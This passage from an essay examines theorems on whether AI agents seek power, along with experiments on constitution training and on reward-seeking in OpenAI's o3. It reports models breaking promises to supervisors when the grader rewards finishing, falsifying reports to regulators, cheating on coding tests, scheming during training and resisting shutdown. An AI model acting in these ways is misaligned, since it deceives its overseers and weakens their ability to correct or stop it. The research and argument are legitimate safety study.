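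The experiment started with Mistral 7B, a small language model, which was trained to be helpful without any concern for safety. A much larger model then repeatedly criticised and revised the small model's answers to harmful requests, using one constitution. The small model learned from 500 of these revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful examples. It never needed to see the constitution, so this was imitation learning with a document as its parameter.

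The revised answers often differed only in their reasons. When someone asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, all four constitutions led to a refusal. The consequentialist refusal was based on the plan doing more harm than good, and the deontological one on the co-worker's dignity and rights.

These reasons affected what the models later said about ethics. Del Pinal and colleagues asked each model whether it would endorse moral statements that had not appeared in its training. They also trained some models only on requests involving harassment and others only on requests involving illegal acts. The table shows how often the answers agreed with each theory.

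| Constitution and training requests | Agrees with utilitarianism | Agrees with deontology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, varied requests | 82% | 13% |
| Deontological, varied requests | 16% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84% | 32% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 75% | 56% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 60% | 94% |

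Swapping one constitution for the other reversed which theory the model agreed with more, even when it had learned only from answers about harassment. The other two constitutions are harder to assess. The virtue-trained model agreed with virtue ethics 90% of the time, but the original model already did so 93% of the time. The subordinate model trained on varied requests agreed with deferring to authority less often than the original (33% versus 57%), mainly because it hedged.

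Refusals were much harder to redirect. The original model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 test requests. After training on varied requests, the rate was 4.4% with the virtue constitution, 6.3% with the deontological one, 7.8% with the consequentialist one and 15.8% with the subordinate one. Training on harassment alone gave rates between 18.5% and 35.8%, and the consequentialist model now gave the fewest harmful answers. The training process was therefore retargetable over stated moral beliefs, but with every constitution it produced a model that refused most harmful requests.

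We can't tell from this which constitution would make a model less likely to seek power. A model can endorse maximising happiness without choosing its acts that way, and none of the tests gave it a chance to gain influence or avoid shutdown. The virtue constitution is the only one of the four that mentions shutdown. It instructs the assistant to refuse to "will its own shutdown as an act of humiliation", though it allows for reasoned termination. The model trained on it refused harmful requests most often, but the same text might give that model a reason to resist some operators.

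### Serving whatever the grader wants

A model may also have a fixed character that leaves its behaviour open to redirection. Suppose reinforcement learning has taught it to do whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. This aim stays the same in every situation, but the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards that. Asking the model may not help, since it may recognise the question as a test and give the answer it expects the grader to reward.

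Their method separates the two by changing the model's beliefs. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The documents describe what each side wants but not how AI models behave, so the model can't copy its behaviour from them. If each copy does what it was taught the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

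The contrast is needed because a model that learns only about the grader's preferences may infer that users share them. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style.

They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Most tests concerned harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. There was much less change when the conflict was between users, leadership and the law, with no grader involved.

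Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it couldn't finish the job without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

Exchanging the two preferences is a permutation, so we can apply the definition of retargetability directly. The early version was more likely to keep its promise than break it under both beliefs, though its beliefs affected how often it lied. The late version favoured breaking the promise under one belief and keeping it under the other, so swapping the preferences could change its choice in either direction. The two versions differed in a similar way in a test where the model had to decide whether to falsify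 reports to regulators.

An agent that kept promises because it cared about honesty would do so under both beliefs. We can therefore learn little about the late version's character from its good behaviour when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. The same could happen to a model that developers train on a constitution, if it learns that graders reward honest answers but never comes to value honesty. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such training might only update such a model's beliefs about what earns a reward.

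Their method also identified models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one coding-style comparison, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one cheating model, but only from 2 to 15 for another. The evidence from ordinary training is more limited, because it comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain in some of them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

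None of these tests measured power-seeking. In the earlier choice between shutdown and five ways of staying on, a reward-seeker would stay on under five of the six beliefs it could have about which outcome its grader rewards. But if the operators could reliably make it believe that the grader rewards shutdown, it would shut down.

A reward-seeker might have a more direct reason to want power, because controlling the grader would secure its reward whatever the grader currently prefers. Højmark and colleagues mention this as an extreme possibility. They also distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid modification or gain influence later, but they can't separate the two with their measurements, because both models do what the grader prefers while it is observing them.

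### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers train models on many kinds of task to make their skills widely useful. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, proposes that this variety makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts during training, spread evenly over several environments. In one attempt out of 100, it works out what the grader rewards and does that. In the rest, it relies on a habit that suits only the current environment. Both approaches always succeed, and each success strengthens the approach the model used.

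| Environments | Successes for each habit | Successes for working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 100 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 100 |

Each habit gets far more practice than the general strategy when there are ten environments, but with a thousand, the general strategy gets ten times as much as any habit. If the model began by thinking about the grader only once in 1,000 attempts, it would take about 999 environments for the general strategy to get as much practice as each habit. *Physics of RL* similarly finds that enough variety can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking.

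The calculation assumes that success in one environment strengthens the strategy in all the others, a condition also stated in a comment on *Physics of RL*. If the model learned to think about the grader separately in each environment, those 100 successes would also be divided among the environments, and variety would give the strategy no advantage.

Variety in training should also help other strategies that work everywhere, including honestly trying to do what the user wants. It favours reward-seeking over honesty only if reward-seeking earns more reward or the model was more inclined to it from the start. Reward-seeking would earn more, for example, when a flawed grader scores convincing answers above correct ones.

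*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) offers a way to make such arguments quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Measuring these pressures could help developers find which part of training encourages an unwanted trait and change that part. The framework covers how traits spread, but a trait can spread without giving the model any use for power.

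Safety researchers call a model a schemer if it plays along during training to serve a hidden long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer resembles a reward-seeker in having one aim that applies everywhere, so varied training might favour either. But the schemer must also keep track of why it is playing along and when to stop. If it never needs that extra reasoning during training, the reasoning may fade and leave a model that only seeks reward.

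## What a missing retargetable parameter would show

Suppose developers build an agent whose choices no change of goal can redirect. What we can conclude from this depends on where retargetability enters the argument that AI systems will probably seek power. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent's decision procedure is retargetable, so permuting its parameter can redirect it towards the options that come with power.
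2. Those options contain n copies of the options the agent has without power.
3. We know so little about the parameter that we should treat all its permutations as equally likely.

If all three are true, the agent favours power with a probability of at least n/(n + 1), leaving ties aside. Retargetability and the copies produce an orbit-level tendency, which is only a count of parameters, and our ignorance lets us treat that count as a probability. In the earlier example, where an agent could shut down or stay on in any of five ways, a maximiser stays on with probability 5/6. We don't need to know the six utilities as long as they all differ, because the count is then the same in every orbit.

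### Agents that no goal can redirect

This section drops the premise that the procedure is retargetable. The table compares the maximiser with three agents whose responses to a shutdown request do not depend on their utility functions.

| Agent | Permutations under which it stays on |
|---|---|
| Picks the outcome with the highest utility | 600 of 720 |
| Always switches off | 0 of 720 |
| Always blocks the switch | 720 of 720 |
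| Switches off in the morning, blocks the switch in the afternoon | none or all, depending on the time |

All four agents have the same options, and we know equally little about their utility functions. Without retargetability, we can't predict anything from these facts.

An agent without a retargetable parameter may still seek power. Turner and Tadepalli prove only that retargetability is sufficient for a tendency towards power, so concluding that an agent without it won't seek power would be denying the antecedent. For example, an agent with a fixed disposition to keep power will keep it whatever its utility function, whereas the maximiser accepts shutdown under a sixth of the permutations.

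The agent that always blocks the switch trivially meets the technical definition of retargetable, because no parameter makes it favour shutdown. But the inference also fails for agents that don't meet the definition. Suppose an agent has four possible outcomes with four different utilities, and one of the outcomes is shutdown. The agent accepts shutdown under one chosen arrangement of the utilities, under the five others that leave the fourth outcome's utility in place, and under the three that swap the chosen arrangement's utilities in two separate pairs. It stays on under the other 15 of the 24 arrangements. Every permutation turns at least one of the nine shutdown arrangements into one of those nine, so no permutation turns them all into arrangements under which the agent stays on. The agent therefore isn't retargetable away from shutdown, yet it stays on under most of its parameters.

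If an agent isn't retargetable, we can't predict its behaviour by counting possible goals when we know little about it. We have to examine its particular rules or character. We wouldn't need to count goals for a maximiser either if we knew its goal, but a goal can be harder to interpret than a rule. If an agent follows a rule to switch off when asked, we can predict from the rule alone that it will accept shutdown. An agent that wants to keep a library open might accept shutdown if somebody else can run the library and resist if nobody can, so we also need to know its options.

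We may not know which character the agent acquired in training. If we think there is a 5% chance that it learned to block the switch, we should also think there is a 5% chance that it will block the switch. But we have to base that estimate on evidence about training, because characters have no natural set of permutations to count.

### Whether "most" means "probably"

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. The theorems show that a good reward function has many bad permutations, but we want to know what will happen when designers choose the function with some care. Thorstad argues that the theorems show, at most, that designers should use some judgement. Choosing well may be difficult, but showing that it is requires a separate argument.

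The probability that the agent stays on can change a lot when the permutations are not equally likely. Suppose training makes each utility function that ranks shutdown first 45 times as likely as each of the others. There are still 600 permutations that favour staying on and 120 that favour shutdown, but the probability that the agent stays on is now only 10%. But even a much lower probability may be too high. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

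In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, so permutations of them matter only if the agent could easily have had those other values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half the permutations of these values favour robbery. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), three quarters of the permutations would favour a crime. But having more crimes available hardly makes him more likely to have turned out a criminal.

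This is a good objection to counting all permutations equally. It is less convincing where training gives an agent no information about which outcomes to value, and Krakovna and Kramar restrict the count to such cases by including only goals that are compatible with the agent's behaviour in training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which other researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Both goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end, had been compatible with its training.

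Krakovna and Kramar's result holds even if the designers chose the training reward well, because that reward doesn't determine how the agent values states it has never visited. But to get a probability from their count, they have to assume that training picks a compatible goal at random. *The Veto Variable* comments that their approach still relies on an idealisation, which is now compatibility with training rather than optimality.

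The CoinRun agent had learned to go to the end of the level, and it carried this over to new levels rather than assigning arbitrary values to unfamiliar states. This suggests that the choice isn't random. An agent that had learned to comply with its operators' requests might likewise comply with a shutdown request.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, so their proof doesn't cover an agent that learns only rules. Such an agent can still learn the wrong rule, though the consequences differ from those of learning the wrong goal. If the operator is always the person at the control desk during training, the agent might learn to obey the operator or to obey whoever sits at the desk, and its behaviour in training would be the same. In the second case, an intruder could take control of the agent by sitting down at the desk.

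### From keeping options open to taking over

An agent can keep its options open without threatening anyone. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, on which many intelligent agents would probably pursue something such as power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He gives the example that he hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

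He also thinks that the shutdown results mostly support a later step in the argument. They may explain why people couldn't switch off a system that was trying to take over, but not why the system would try. This seems right, although an agent that resists shutdown could do serious damage without wanting to take over, because its operators might be unable to stop it when it makes a simple mistake.

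Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each of them is certain to get any pizza they suggest, so they all have complete power over the order. But if they wanted different pizzas and refused to defer, one person's power would limit another's. Tarsney leaves open when agents would have a reason to disempower others.

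*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) examines what an agent would do if its desires were random. It assumes that we expect the agent to like every possible world equally, that the agent is as likely to like a world more than expected as less, and that knowing how much it likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. The agent may also care about how it acts, so two acts never lead to the same world. In a single choice between two acts, it is then equally likely to prefer either, as the painting robot was equally likely to start with red or blue when its utility function covered every command.

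Gallow finds three biases when there are more acts or further choices to come. One is that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because the value of a gamble is an average and so is less often extreme. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being best. This bias doesn't clearly favour power, since the results of taking over or redesigning oneself may be hard to predict.

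The agent is also often more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Two of the three possible results then involve keeping its desires. If how much it likes each result is drawn independently from the same distribution, its favourite is one of those two with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

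Gallow's remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, but this doesn't always help the agent survive. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. There are eleven plans, one for each number of rounds from zero to ten, and all but one begin with roulette. An agent that is equally likely to choose any plan has a 10 in 11 chance of playing at least one round, and only a 47% chance of surviving the game.

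An agent can also be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do either. Gallow points out that a person who has to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Similarly, an agent might be unlikely to exterminate humanity even if it is more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

Thorstad also asks whether designers could easily fix the problem. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are five states outside it in which the agent stays on, an agent that maximises utility over all 105 enters Dreamland under about 95% of the permutations of its utilities.

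A sophisticated agent might see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but Thorstad argues that counting states would then be a poor way to predict whether it would accept shutdown. A defender of the theorem could reply that the difference between a library and a power station often matters to an agent's goals, while the difference between two ways of counting sheep rarely does. This would explain why Dreamland doesn't attract the agent, but it assumes something about what the agent cares about, which we can't do if we know nothing about its goals.

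Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges a different step, the claim that nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources. This claim requires an account of what it means for an act to promote a goal. Sharadin examines two kinds of account, one based on probability and the other on how well the act fits the goal, and argues that neither supports the claim.

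If these critics are right, the theorem may never have given us a strong reason to expect a maximiser to take over, so showing that the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that follows rules or virtues removes only a weak reason for concern. But Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank is that he has scruples, so his objection works best for agents that already have something like the rules or virtues their designers want to give them.

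Two of Thorstad's 2024 objections concern whether capable agents would lack such scruples. He thinks it odd to model an agent as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't, and notes that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. In the later paper, he reports telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood the problem, but a model whose only goal was its grader's approval could have given the same answer.

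### When more power suits every goal

Some of Tarsney's results don't depend on counting. Suppose an agent cares about three outcomes. In a weak position, it can give any one of them a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give any one of them 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. An expected utility maximiser prefers the strong position whichever outcome it likes best, unless it values all three equally.

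Tarsney proves this for cases where the set of lotteries available in the weaker position lies strictly inside the set available in the stronger one. For any lottery in the weaker position, the stronger position then offers a similar lottery that is slightly better. An agent that values the outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 can expect 6.25 in the weak position and 8.5 in the strong one, so it would accept up to a 26% risk of the worst outcome to move from the weak position to the strong one.

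Knowing the agent's goal doesn't change this prediction, so Thorstad's point about permutations doesn't weaken it. But real choices rarely offer such a complete improvement. Money may help with many aims, but earning it takes time that a person could have spent on something else.

When neither of two positions is better in every way, the one an agent is predicted to choose can depend on its type of goal. This is why Tarsney found that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict agents' choices. The proof compares two branches of a decision tree. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. The table gives the expected utility of the best choice in each branch.

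| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | .917 |
| Nine outcomes worth 0, one worth 1 | .111 | .25 |

Permuting the utilities within either row doesn't change which branch is better, so each branch is better throughout one of the two orbits. Whichever branch we call more powerful, agents of one type will reliably choose the other. Tarsney's conditions require distributions to leave out no region of possible goals, but distributions that meet them can come as close as we like to either row.

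This problem fades as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an expected utility maximiser, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that nearly absolute power would tempt most such agents, unless they already expected good results without it or had a lot to lose by seeking it. If nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is risky, the theorems may be little help in predicting what future AI systems will do.

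Rules and virtues therefore help most where a maximiser has a real chance of near-absolute power. Giving the maximiser a different goal about outcomes would hardly help, since power would serve the new goal too. A reliable prohibition on seizing power would rule out that option however useful it was. An agent that cared only about whether its present act was honest would have no reason to deceive people to gain power, although it might still take power it could gain honestly.

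### Turner's later reservations

Turner has become more cautious about what his theorems imply about trained systems. When he published the 2022 paper, he said that the 2021 paper strongly made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's aim, and that the 2022 paper made it less strongly. He still thought the results were informative about agents that choose plans by their outcomes, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce.

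In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner says there isn't good evidence that future language models will become an existential risk without anyone asking them to carry out a large task. He worries more about people turning AIs into agents and giving them large projects. He also fears misuse by governments, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and the concentration of wealth and power in opaque systems and their owners.

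Some models in the previous section hid exploits or gained unauthorised access to answers, which is some evidence that ordinary tasks can also lead to unwanted behaviour. But they weren't seeking power over people, so this behaviour doesn't refute Turner's claim about existential risk.

If Turner is right about the main dangers, our ignorance of an AI's goals matters less than the goals people give it. A user's instruction is a parameter, and if a dictator asks an AI to help him stay in power, we don't need to count permutations to predict that it would seek power. The missing parameter would then be an advantage for a different reason, because people couldn't redirect the agent towards such a project. But a fixed character doesn't prevent misuse if the developers chose that character to serve themselves.

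### The cost in usefulness

Retargetability also makes an AI system useful for many tasks. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a good learning algorithm should be able to train agents for whatever results people want, not only agents that clean rooms. Turner notes that an agent that only imitates may never learn a backflip if nobody can demonstrate one.

An agent can be retargetable among ordinary tasks without being retargetable away from shutdown. Suppose customers want an agent that can perform any of 100 tasks, and ten of these require it to resist being switched off. An agent that always switches off when asked can't do those ten, but it can still do the other 90, and a new instruction can redirect it from any of them to any other.

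That loss could be large if the ten tasks are the most valuable. Turner suggests that people may want capable agents to seek power on their behalf, and a general prohibition on gaining influence would rule this out. It might also rule out harmless work such as winning customers or negotiating a contract. Developers would have to decide which kinds of power to forbid, and a narrower prohibition would leave more loopholes.

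Developers can also keep the flexibility in the training process by training a separate system for each job. A hospital could then use one system to schedule operations and another to order supplies, and neither would take on a new goal from its users. The hospital would have to pay for more training, and it couldn't hand over a new job until a system had been trained for it.

Developers also don't have to specify a fixed character case by case, because an agent that judges each act by a standard can respond to situations nobody listed. But they can't test how it applies the standard in every situation.

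Competition could make even a small disadvantage important. Suppose equal numbers of companies use restricted and unrestricted agents, and the unrestricted group grows by 10% a year while the restricted group grows by 5%. After 20 years, 72% of the companies use unrestricted agents. Turner's worry about automating economic decisions involves the same pressure, since a company may give up human control because its rivals have.

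Restricted agents won't always grow more slowly. A bank may pay more for an agent that never falsifies an account, and customers may avoid a system that could resist being switched off. Where unrestricted agents do have an advantage, a rule binding every company could remove it, but someone would have to detect and punish companies that secretly broke the rule.
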